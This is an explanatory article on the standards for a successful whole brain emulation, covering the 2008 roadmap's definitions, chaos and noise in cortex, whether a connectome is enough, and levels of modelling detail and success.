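# What counts as a successful whole brain emulation

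## Simulation, emulation and the need for a standard of success

A whole brain emulation (WBE) is a computer model that copies a particular brain's working parts closely enough to do what that brain does. People also call the idea mind uploading. Nobody has built such a model of a human brain, but *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap for doing so, following a 2007 workshop at Oxford.

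Neuroscientists already run large computer models of brain tissue, and all of them are called simulations. The same word would cover two very different models of a human brain. One might settle into deep sleep, with its model cells firing and falling silent together in the slow waves that electrodes record from a sleeping person. Another could do a bookkeeper's job, entering the invoices, finding the mistake in last month's accounts and explaining it to the owner. Sandberg and Bostrom put both on a single scale of success, with sleep waves near the middle and a human job near the top. It is an open question where between those two points emulation begins.

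Under one proposed standard, the intellectual-work threshold, a model counts as an emulation only if it can do a substantial share of the original brain's intellectual work. The accompanying rule of thumb for human brains, the verbal-thought rule, is that the model must be able to express coherent verbal thought or learn to do so.

### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical signals on its branches. When its voltage passes a limit, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that runs down a long fibre towards other neurons. The fibre meets other neurons at contact points called synapses, where the spike releases a chemical that pushes the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with use, which is a large part of how brains learn and remember. The human brain has about 86 billion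 neurons (Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*).

A connectome is a map of neurons and the synapses that connect them. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) lists about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans* and several for the fruit fly. For the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A similar block of human cortex contained about 16,000 identified cells, of which people had fully checked 104. Images of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution would take up 2 to 2.8 trillion gigabytes.

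Even a perfect connectome is only a wiring diagram. A model also needs the strength of each synapse and how easily each neuron fires, which receptors and ion channels determine. The electron microscopes used to make nearly all connectomes record little about these receptors and channels.

### Scan, build, run

The proposed procedure begins with a scan. The version that Sandberg and Bostrom consider technologically simplest destroys the brain. Technicians fix or freeze the tissue, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice. Zanichelli and colleagues would record activity from the living brain before the scan, because the wiring does not determine how strongly and how often the neurons fire.

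Software then turns the images into a model by tracing each fibre from slice to slice, finding the synapses, sorting the cells into types and estimating the values that the equations need. A computer then runs the model, calculating at each small time step how every part changes in response to the parts connected to it. A brain without a body would have no sensory input and no way to act, so the model also needs simulated or robotic senses and limbs, surroundings to act in, and at least a rough substitute for the hormones and other chemicals that reach the brain through the blood.

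Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a brain could be emulated without anyone understanding how it produces thought. They hold that a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change would be enough. If rhythmic firing across the cortex matters for thinking, and the rhythm arises from the properties of neurons, then a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm without anyone programming it in. How small the parts have to be, whether whole neurons or the molecules inside them, is a separate dispute.

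### Same outputs, or same workings

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. An emulator of an old computer models its processor and memory so that the old machine's programs can run on new hardware. It doesn't model the original electronics, because the programs depend only on the stored bits and what happens to them. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. Koene (2006) had drawn a similar distinction between simulations in neuroscience, which explore a limited set of effects, and emulations, which aim to match the function of the original, individual brain.

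A footnote in the 2008 roadmap gives a formal version. Describe the original system by a state *x*(*t*), which lists everything about it that matters at time *t*. For a brain this might be every neuron's voltage and every synapse's strength. A rule *f* takes the current state and the input *I* and yields the next state, and a rule *g* reads the output *O* off the state:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

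The model has a state *X*(*t*) and its own rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the original if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the original if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. (The footnote's formula actually bounds the gap between the two states, while its wording speaks of outputs. The wording is the better guide, since a simulation with quite different innards may have no states that one could subtract from the original's.)

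A computer can qualify only because of the relabelling clause. It doesn't have a neuron's membrane voltage, but it can store a number that represents the voltage and changes as the voltage would.

The definition also assumes that a computer can run *f*. Sandberg and Bostrom base this assumption on the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can compute every function that a physical process can. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, treats it as contestable whether the thesis applies to the brain. Even if the thesis holds, it doesn't establish that anyone could build a computer fast enough to run *f*.

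Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would either have the memory trace or report that there was none.

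### A circuit and a lookup table

A toy example from Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, makes the difference exact. Take a circuit with two memory cells, *x* and *y*, each holding 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input *u*, also 0 or 1, and its output is whatever *x* holds. Then it updates. The new *x* is the old *y*. The new *y* is 1 if the old *x* and the input differ, and 0 if they agree. Started with both cells at 0 and given the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the circuit runs like this:

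| Step | Input *u* | *x* | *y* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A lookup table could store the output that the circuit would give for every possible history of inputs. The entry for "1, 0" would be 1, and the entry for "1, 0, 1" would be 0. To cover every history of up to 20 inputs, the table needs about two million entries, while the circuit needs two cells. But the table gives the same outputs as the circuit for all of those histories, so it is a flawless simulation.

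The table does not emulate the circuit. The circuit has four possible states and the table has a different state for each history, so no one-to-one relabelling can turn one into the other. A second copy of the circuit that stored every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 would count as an emulation, because swapping the labels back recovers the original rule.

The difference between the circuit and the table shows when someone intervenes. Forcing *x* to 1 at step 3 of the run above changes the circuit's output at step 5 from 1 to 0. The table has no *x* to force, and rewriting one of its entries would not change any other.

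A critic who cares only about inputs and outputs can reply that the table and the circuit are the same machine. If we group together all the histories after which the table would behave identically from then on, we get exactly four groups, which match the circuit's four states. Kanai and Ma accept that their own earlier theory, which compared systems in this way, has this consequence. They propose comparing what happens inside the systems as well, under every intervention that the systems' physical parts allow.

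Kanai and Ma also describe a harder case, in which the circuit is laid out as a long chain with a fresh pair of cells for each step, so that nothing is ever overwritten. The chain follows the same equations and gives the same outputs for as long as it lasts. But holding *y* at 1 throughout a run means changing one part of the circuit and many parts of the chain, so they count the two as different mechanisms. They leave open whether the difference matters for consciousness, which is their subject. The chain matters for the 2008 definition because whether *F* equals *f* depends on what counts as a part and a state, and nobody has settled that for a brain.

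### Why exact prediction cannot be the test

If the brain is chaotic, no emulation judged on predicting the original brain's activity spike for spike could pass for long. In a chaotic system, a small error grows on average in proportion to *e*^(λ*t*), where λ is the rate of growth. With λ equal to 1 per second, an error of one millionth reaches size 1 after ln(1,000,000) seconds, or about 14. A measurement a thousand times finer would delay this by only about seven seconds.

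There is good evidence that cortex behaves in roughly this way. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues found that in living rats, one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 more among the neurons it contacts. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) used a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons. They saved the model's complete state mid-run and restarted it twice, changing only the random numbers that represent noise in the cells. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as in unrelated runs. They then made the noise identical in both runs and added a single spike to one of them. The runs still diverged, though more slowly, until their activity was completely different.

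The exponential formula is still a simplification. Monteforte and Wolf (2011) studied a minimal model of a cortical circuit and found that infinitesimal disturbances die away, while one added spike, or a disturbance at a single synapse, makes the circuit's activity diverge exponentially from its original course. A modeller's errors are never infinitesimal, so this stability is of little help. In the rat model, even a current so weak that it moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds led to the same divergence as the other disturbances.

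Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that, by their strict definition, nobody can simulate a chaotic system, let alone emulate it, and that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. They suggest a softer standard, in which the model's error should stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original might have done.

The brain is very noisy. A spike arriving at a synapse often fails to trigger the release of chemicals, and Nolte and colleagues cite an estimate that, for one kind of connection between large cortical cells, release succeeds only about one time in ten in the living animal. In their paired restarts, the two runs disagree on nearly every spike, yet both are genuine continuations of the same circuit. To meet the softer standard, an emulation would have to be another such continuation. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that computer-generated random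 numbers could supply the noise, unless the brain's randomness has some hidden structure that matters.

A scan of dead tissue would miss whatever the brain held only as ongoing activity. According to the roadmap, the likely result is amnesia for the time just before the scan. Yet patients whose brain activity stopped during near-drowning in cold water, a much worse interruption than a few misplaced spikes, have recovered both their abilities and their identity. An emulation's exact starting state therefore seems to matter less than its structure.

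The softer standard, which is proposed only as a definition that "may be possible", does not guard against errors that accumulate. Random errors tend to cancel over time, but a consistent one, such as a synapse model that always learns slightly too fast, could stay smaller than the noise at every moment and still, over a year, lead the model to behave in ways the original never would have.

Chaos also does not justify dropping the spikes from a model and keeping only average firing rates. Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, points out that failure to reproduce a response does not show that rates capture everything about the system. The rat model supports his point, because weak input of the kind that reaches the cortex from the senses briefly overcame the chaos and made neurons fire at times that were reliable to the millisecond. Some of what a brain does is therefore repeatable,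 and a model has to reproduce it. A bookkeeper who adds up the same column on two mornings produces different spikes each time but will probably reach the same total, so a fair test would compare the totals.

### Simulating a brain and duplicating one

Philosophers make a related distinction between simulating a brain and duplicating it, which helps test how sharp the 2008 distinction is. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (Brinz, 2026) starts with a simple model of a forest fire. Each square of a grid is empty, holds a tree or holds a burning tree, and fire spreads to neighbouring trees. A laptop running the model simulates the fire because the charges in its memory map onto the squares. A duplicate must also have the physical properties that the model describes, and the same kind of physical process must drive the change. If students light and remove candles on a chessboard according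 to the rules, the board has the right properties because the candles burn, but it isn't a duplicate because the students spread the fire. If they instead stand matches close enough together and light one, the fire spreads by itself, and the board duplicates the forest fire as far as the model describes it.

By this standard, no digital computer could duplicate a brain. Brinz applies it to a 2008 model of the mammalian cortex and thalamus, and finds that a duplicate would need, among other things, synapses that respond to dopamine and signals carried by moving ions. Even setting the biology aside, he does not think a digital machine duplicates the brain's computations. When a modelled neuron's activity doubles, a pattern of bits changes in the computer, but no voltage doubles. The memory cells that represent two connected neurons are also in no closer causal contact than those that represent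 two unconnected ones.

Kanai and Ma are more permissive. They think that if consciousness is a matter of computation, it depends on realization rather than simulation or duplication. This means that the machine's own physical workings must have the relevant causal organization, whatever they are made of. In their toy example, memory cells controlled by a clock qualify as long as interfering with them has the right effects. So the two papers disagree about whether an ordinary computer can have the right kind of inner workings. The 2008 definition fits the permissive view, since it allows any one-to-one relabelling.

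In both accounts, a brain can be copied only in certain respects. Brinz defines duplication relative to a chosen scientific model. In his example, a mechanical heart duplicates a real one as a pump, while a heart printed from human cells duplicates its anatomy but cannot pump. He answers the objection that no two natural systems match exactly by saying that a model comes with its own margin of error. That is a reasonable answer for hearts, because everyone knows what a heart is for. For a brain, someone still has to say which properties count and how much error is too much, and "internal causal dynamics at a suitable level" specifies neither.

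A standard based on intellectual work fills part of the gap, because it specifies what the dynamics must be good enough to do. It also avoids the old objection that simulating something does not reproduce it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, notes that a simulated rainstorm is not wet but a simulated computer is a computer. Wetness depends on the material, whereas being a computer depends only on how the parts are organized. He argues that consciousness also depends only on organization, which biological theorists of consciousness deny. Whether an account balances does not depend on what the machine is made of, so one can check a model's bookkeeping without first settling whether the model is conscious.

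However, the ability to do intellectual work is not enough to make a model a successful emulation. Ordinary accounting software balances books without copying anyone's brain, and a large enough lookup table could match every answer a bookkeeper gives. The intellectual-work threshold makes sense only in addition to the requirement that the model run on the brain's own dynamics.

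## How much of the brain must be modelled, and in what detail

A model can run on the brain's own dynamics only if it contains the parts that produce them. Some definitions of emulation are therefore based on how many neurons a model has, how they connect and how much goes on inside each one. Researchers can apply such a definition before the model has run. They can also apply it to a model of a worm or a fly, which can't be judged by whether it could do a person's job.

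### The minimal brain emulation

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives the most explicit definition of this kind, that of a minimal brain emulation. The model must include approximately all of the brain's neurons. An accurate connectome, down to the individual synapse, must constrain the wiring, which excludes models that connect neurons at random or by statistical rules. The neurons must be of diverse types, because real ones differ in whether they excite or inhibit their neighbours and in how they respond to input. Each must be at least a point neuron, a simple model that has no spatial shape, sums its inputs and fires when the total passes a limit. The model must also run on the timescale of spikes, so one that tracks only average activity over half a second doesn't qualify.

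Zanichelli and colleagues call this baseline necessary but not sufficient. A model that meets it is a candidate, and they would separately measure how closely it matches the brain by comparing its predictions with the biological original.

Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion piece for general readers, sets a stricter standard, which he calls biologically faithful emulation. He offers it as a working definition because the field has no official one.

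| Feature | Minimal brain emulation | Biologically faithful emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Approximately all | All |
| Wiring | Accurate connectome | Verified connectome |
| Cell types | Diverse | Diverse, including non-neural cells |
| Neuron model | At least point neurons | Neurons divided into many compartments |
| Timing | Timescale of spikes | Milliseconds |
| Plasticity | Not listed | Full growth and pruning of connections |
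| Neuromodulators | Not listed | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Body | Not listed | Virtual body |

A compartment is a short stretch of a neuron's branches with its own voltage, so a neuron with many compartments can process signals differently on different branches. Neuromodulators are chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how neurons respond to other signals. They act more slowly and over wider areas than signals at a single synapse. Schons notes that today's models leave out both neuromodulators and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

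If an emulation is judged by its thinking, the most serious omission from the minimal list is plasticity, the ability of synapses to change. A minimal emulation could have synapses with fixed strengths. It might still use much of what the original brain knew, but it would form no lasting memories. A simulated bookkeeper, for example, would have to learn about each new client again every day.

### What the missing 5% could contain

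Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as covering the whole brain if it includes at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. An earlier version of their report required 90% of the neurons and had no condition on volume. They introduced the threshold because researchers use "whole brain" inconsistently, and they don't derive it from any finding about how many neurons a brain can do without.

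Five percent of the human brain's 86 billion neurons is 4.3 billion, about as many as in 60 mouse brains. About 68 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. That leaves about 18 billion for everything else, including the whole cortex, and a model could omit nearly a quarter of those and still meet the condition on neuron count. The condition on volume limits how large a region a modeller may leave out, but it does not prevent the modeller from omitting scattered neurons within the remaining regions.

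It matters which neurons are missing. People need the two hippocampi to form new memories of events, yet these structures make up far less than 5% of the brain, by either neuron count or volume. A model without them would count as whole, but it would have the same trouble with new clients as a model without plasticity. A model without a cerebellum would fall far short of 95%, but some of the few people born without one have learned to walk and talk, though late and with difficulty.

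Even a careful test of individual neurons could mislead. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which proposes a way to find out which neurons a connectome-based model can do without, includes a measure of how two removals interact. If *D* is the fidelity that the model loses, the measure for neurons *i* and *j* amounts to

*γ* = *D*(*i* and *j*) − *D*(*i*) − *D*(*j*)

Suppose two neurons can stand in for each other. Removing either one lowers the model's fidelity by 1 percentage point, but removing both lowers it by 30. Then *γ* is 28 percentage points, and testing the neurons one at a time would make both seem dispensable. Tests of pairs can likewise miss groups of three that matter only together. A human brain has about 3.7 × 10²¹ pairs of neurons, so nobody could test even all the pairs. Losing a random, scattered 5% of neurons would probably do much less harm than losing one small region, but a percentage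 doesn't specify which neurons are lost.

Requiring an accurate connectome raises the same problem for synapses. Software that traces fibres through a stack of images occasionally loses one or joins it to the wrong neighbour. Schons gives 0.001% as an example of an error rate that sounds safe. A one-centimetre fibre crosses half a million 20-nanometre slices, so at that rate per slice it would have about five errors, and an error near its start could disconnect everything beyond it. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) points out that missed synapses could erase or distort memories. The emulated person would then have a form of amnesia, which counting neurons would not detect.

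### Eleven levels of detail

The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom lists eleven levels at which one could model a brain, adapted from a scheme by the workshop participant John Fiala. From level 4 onward, each level adds detail to the one before it.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as functional modules, and the links between them |
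| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Spikes and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages and the effects of modulators |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
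| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join into larger structures |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those structures sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A minimal brain emulation is at level 4. A biologically faithful emulation, which models neuronal compartments and neuromodulators, is roughly at level 5 and includes some of level 6.

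More detailed models require less understanding of how the brain works, but more data and computing power. A model at level 1 needs little computing power, but its builders must understand how the brain represents and processes information, which nobody does. A model at level 10 relies on well-understood mechanics, but needs far more computing power and an enormous quantity of simple data, such as the type and position of every molecule.

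An informal poll at the 2007 workshop produced a rough consensus for levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that the first emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9, though mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. This is reasonable, because early modellers won't know what they can safely leave out. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, and that a full account of the brain's computation would probably take level 6 or finer. Although the poll set the roadmap's focus, it only recorded the opinions of a small group with an interest in the subject.

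The numbered levels are not sharply separated. Modellers often divide a neuron into thousands of compartments and then merge them to save computing time. Linssen and Koene report that the error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, and that no established rule specifies how many are enough. A single model could also mix levels. Sandberg and Bostrom compare this with emulating an old computer, where a calculation needs only the right result but an analogue video effect may need a detailed model of the electronics.

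### Scale separation

An emulation at any level above the atom can work only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour does not depend on small-scale detail. Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate this with a laser, in which huge numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. The light settles into a few patterns called modes. A physicist can accurately predict how these grow and decay from equations for the modes alone, because the atoms and the modes operate on such different scales that the details of the atoms do not matter.

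Turbulent water has no such gap. Large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones, and the small eddies affect the large ones. According to the roadmap, predicting the large scale therefore requires simulating every smaller scale.

The formal definition of emulation shows why this matters. Suppose that the true next state depends not only on the present state *X* and the input *I* but also on some fine detail *y* that the model leaves out:

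*X*(*t*+1) = *F*(*I*, *X*(*t*), *y*(*t*))

The modeller can drop *y* if its effects average out, or replace it with random numbers if they amount to noise with known statistics. But if *y* carries information, for instance because a neuron stores part of a memory in the state of its proteins, then no rule for *X* alone can be right, because two brains with the same *X* will behave differently. The modeller then has to add *y* to the state and check whether the details one level further down can be dropped or replaced with random numbers. If they can't be at any level, the modeller has to simulate the whole microscale, and Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

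*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) considers several ways an emulation might leave out detail. A simple model of how a synapse passes on signals and changes strength might replace its detailed chemistry, and concentrations might replace individual molecules. The roadmap considers it less likely that neurons could be replaced with minicolumns, which are small vertical groups of cells in the cortex. An experiment by Houweling and Brecht (2008) supports this caution, since stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's decision about what it sensed. This suggests that individual neurons can matter, but doesn't show whether the molecules inside them do.

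The turbulence example also sets a stricter standard than an emulation needs to meet. Engineers routinely predict the drag on a wing using approximate equations for the average effect of the smallest eddies, instead of simulating them. This gives the right forces even though it gets the paths of individual eddies wrong. An emulation has to meet a similar standard, since chaos rules out predicting a brain spike for spike. A brain could be as sensitive to small disturbances as turbulent water and still allow a good coarse model, provided the disturbances change only which of many acceptable courses its activity takes.

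### Is a connectome enough?

Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that a wiring diagram would not reproduce a mind. The anatomical connectome omits even the direct electrical connections between neurons, as well as serotonin, dopamine, histamine and many other modulators. Modulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts or silence an entire circuit, and in *C. elegans* they affect every neuron and synapse. Hormones from the adrenal and sex glands also influence behaviour, and a drug can make someone sleepy, excited or calm within minutes, probably without altering any connections.

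He argues that this poses a dilemma for emulation. If small-scale chemistry matters because of its function, a model has to include it, and emulation loses the advantage of needing relatively little data. If the biological material itself matters, as biological theories of consciousness hold, no computer model will be conscious, however detailed. He adds that an unconscious model might lack desires, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Without desires it would do nothing of its own accord, so even a billion such minds would solve no problems.

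Strong evidence about modulators shows that a bare connectome isn't enough, but Sandberg and Bostrom never proposed running one. The levels their workshop favoured include synapse states, ion channels, modulators and neurotransmitter concentrations. In Mandelbaum's most damaging case, a model must copy the brain molecule for molecule, but dopamine's influence doesn't imply that such detail is necessary. A modeller might need only dopamine's concentration in each small region and a rule for how it affects each type of cell.

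The argument from motivation depends on whether desire can motivate action without feeling, which Mandelbaum himself treats as unclear. In a brain, modulators and the circuits they act on help determine which action is selected. A model that reproduced those dynamics would start on the next invoice whenever the original would have, whether or not it felt anything. If it sat idle instead, it would visibly fail a test of intellectual work.

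The physicist Richard Jones argues in *Your mind will not be uploaded* that the brain must be modelled at the level of molecules. He compares it with the processor in a phone. No two processors are identical at the atomic scale, but engineers can reliably predict their outputs because they designed the transistors with sharp thresholds that keep physical variation from affecting the logic. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect it to have a level of operation that physical variation doesn't affect. The brain's signals also continually change its physical structure, since learning alters the synapses.

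Jones also argues that molecular detail matters. Ion channels are proteins that change shape when the voltage changes, and other proteins change shape to release chemicals at a synapse or to strengthen it. A protein whose activity depends on which chemicals are bound to it can work as a logic gate. A single-celled amoeba uses networks of such proteins to respond to its surroundings, and neurons inherited this machinery. Jones concludes that a connectome is necessary but far from sufficient, and that specifying the state of a brain completely would require knowing where the relevant molecules are, how many there are and what state they are in.

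The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that brain scientists do find familiar design principles in brains, even though brains evolved. This is mostly an appeal to expertise. A better reply is that scale separation doesn't require a designer. A gas is an undesigned system, yet its pressure doesn't depend on any particular molecule. A neuron's spike also has something of the sharp threshold that Jones admires in transistors, because a neuron either fires or does not.

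Jones's emphasis on randomness also partly weakens his argument. He stresses that water molecules constantly jostle every protein in a cell. A brain that relied on the exact state of one protein at one moment would be very unreliable, so much of what it does must depend on averages over many molecules. But slower changes, such as lasting chemical modifications of proteins or changes in which genes are active, could still hold information for a long time, and they belong to levels 7 and 8.

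*What are memories made of?* (2025) surveyed neuroscientists and found that most agreed long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular or subcellular details, but they did not agree on which feature or scale was critical. The only features that a majority ruled out as too small to matter were those at or below the atomic details of biological molecules. Their median estimate of the chance that someone could extract memories from a preserved brain was 40%, with some sign that the estimates fell into two groups.

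Genetic evidence suggests that missing chemistry would often degrade a model rather than disable it. Linssen and Koene describe a common variant of the COMT gene, whose protein breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. People whose version leaves more dopamine available tend to do better on tests of working memory. Hundreds of places in the genome are associated with intelligence test scores, and each accounts for a tiny part of the difference between people. Many small errors in a model could add up in the same way, or interact to produce something worse. But these are differences among people who can all think and speak, so they can't show what happens when a mechanism is missing entirely.

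Much of the missing knowledge may not have to come from the scan. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth responds to the common complaint that scientists have had the worm's connectome for decades and still cannot simulate the worm. He says they don't know enough about how its types of neurons and synapses function. The case for uploading assumes that decades of separate experiments will supply this knowledge, so that the scan only has to show what is peculiar to one brain. For example, the learning rule for a type of synapse could come from experiments on laboratory tissue, while a given synapse's strength would come from the scan. Schons cites Holler and colleagues (2021), who found that the size of a synapse predicts its strength in mouse cortex. It is unclear how well this holds in other regions, individuals or species.

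### How far wiring fixes activity

Recent work describes more exactly what a connectome leaves undetermined. Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when very different settings inside a neuron produce the same behaviour. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025) treats it as well established that different mixtures of ion channels can yield similar spikes. Recorded spikes therefore do not determine a single mixture.

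Neurons that behave alike do not always go on behaving alike. For example, two neurons might each fire at a rate equal to the sum of two currents, which are 9 and 1 in the first neuron and 1 and 9 in the second, so both fire at 10. If a drug halves the first current in each, one neuron fires at 5.5 and the other at 9.5. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) shows the same problem in central pattern generators, circuits that produce rhythms such as those of walking. Neurons that look equivalent in isolation respond to the same disturbance in highly variable ways, so changing the connections is an unreliable way to switch such a network between rhythms. The paper instead leaves the wiring fixed and switches rhythms with neuromodulation, which means one connectome can support several patterns of activity.

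A model could therefore match both the wiring and every available recording and still go wrong as soon as its circumstances changed. Zanichelli and colleagues accept that passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameters, and they want experiments that deliberately disturb the brain. Determining the parameters is harder because there are so many of them. Schons estimates that a detailed model of one neuron can easily have 50,000.

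Other results are more encouraging about wiring. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) describes a model by Lappalainen and colleagues that began with the connectome of the fruit fly's visual system. The connectome did not supply all the values the model needed, so the researchers found the rest by training the model to detect motion. The trained model predicted many properties of the real cell types. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* presents this as a promising strategy for the retina, where a connectome would be extremely informative but probably not enough by itself. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) also notes the surprising success of models that represent single neurons with very few biological details, but says the approach is unlikely to work everywhere.

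Training has a drawback when the aim is to copy a particular person. Lappalainen and colleagues knew what the fly's visual system was for, so they could choose a training target to match. Nobody could write down such a target for an entire human brain. If someone trained a human connectome to keep accounts, the model might do it well, but the training could add skills that the original never had or overwrite what the scan had preserved. Success at the task would then be poor evidence that the model worked as the original brain did.

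The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) predicts that, even with vastly more computing power, scientists would have to infer what some human neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved challenge.

### Full structure without useful function

A model could meet all five requirements of a minimal brain emulation and still be useless. If it had every neuron and synapse, the right cell types and spikes in real time, but its excitatory synapses were somewhat too strong, activity could spread until the whole network fired together, as in a seizure. If those synapses were too weak, the network could fall silent. The connectome would be equally accurate in both cases, because a wiring diagram does not specify synaptic strengths. Adding plasticity, neuromodulators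 and glia would make the model more biologically realistic, but each addition would also introduce more values that could be wrong.

A simpler model might be enough. Suppose the brain turned out to have a clean separation of scales at level 3, so that averaged activity alone could carry a person's thoughts. A model at that level could keep the original's memories and finish the month's accounts by the same internal steps, described more coarsely. It would fail the minimal standard because it had no spikes, but it would meet Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, which leaves the level of description open.

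*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* proposes using animals with fewer than a million neurons to find out which structures are essential and which are merely nice to have. The answer will depend on what the model must do. A model may need certain ion channels to reproduce the slow waves of sleep, even if those channels matter little for arithmetic, and a model that can do arithmetic may still lack what it needs to remember the result the next day.

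## The 2008 scale of success, from a parts list to a person

A standard for emulation also has to specify what the model must do. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap has a scale for this, which runs from an inventory of the brain's parts to the survival of a person. The scale's nine levels of success describe what a model achieves. They are separate from the roadmap's eleven levels of detail, which describe how detailed the model is. Sandberg and Bostrom give a criterion for every level of success, and their list of research milestones suggests tests for several of them.

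| Level | Name | What it requires | What would show success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all the objects at a chosen size, with their properties and interactions | New tissue samples contain nothing that is missing from the list |
| 1b | Complete scan | A three-dimensional scan of a whole brain at high resolution | Software recovers the correct wiring from test data whose wiring researchers already know |
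| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has a counterpart in the model | Properties deduced from the scan match those measured in living tissue |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of the species' basic brain activity | The model enters states such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species | The model responds appropriately and keeps learning over long periods |
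| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain | The model keeps most of the original's memories and skills; an animal trained before the scan keeps its training |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role and be accepted in it | The model does a normally human job; in the limiting case, acquaintances cannot tell it from the original |
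| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had | No agreed test |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Continuation of the original person, who would have reason to care about the emulation's future as their own | No agreed test |

Sandberg and Bostrom regard the parts list, the scan and the database as useful milestones but not as successful emulations. They call a model of part of a brain, such as a retina, a partial brain emulation, and the scale does not include it.

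Researchers have scanned the whole brains of worms and flies, but the roadmap's complete inventory also includes the electrical behaviour of cells and synapses, which is much harder to obtain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and roughly half the neurons of *C. elegans*, typically at rates too slow to follow the firing of individual neurons. The cost of scanning and tracing has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, a human brain would still cost about $8.6 trillion.

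### From sleep waves to human behaviour

The first level that Sandberg and Bostrom call an emulation is level 3. A model reaches it by simulating the objects in a brain database accurately enough to produce a substantial range of basic activity, such as a slow-wave sleep state or an awake state. At level 4, the model can do and learn everything that members of the species typically can. For a human model, that includes holding a conversation, planning a holiday and learning a new trade over several years.

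This is a very large step. Electrodes can distinguish a sleeping person from one who is awake, but the general pattern of waking activity doesn't show whether someone can follow an argument. A model could have a good claim to level 3 even if it alternated between sleep and wakefulness for years with fixed synapse strengths and never understood a sentence.

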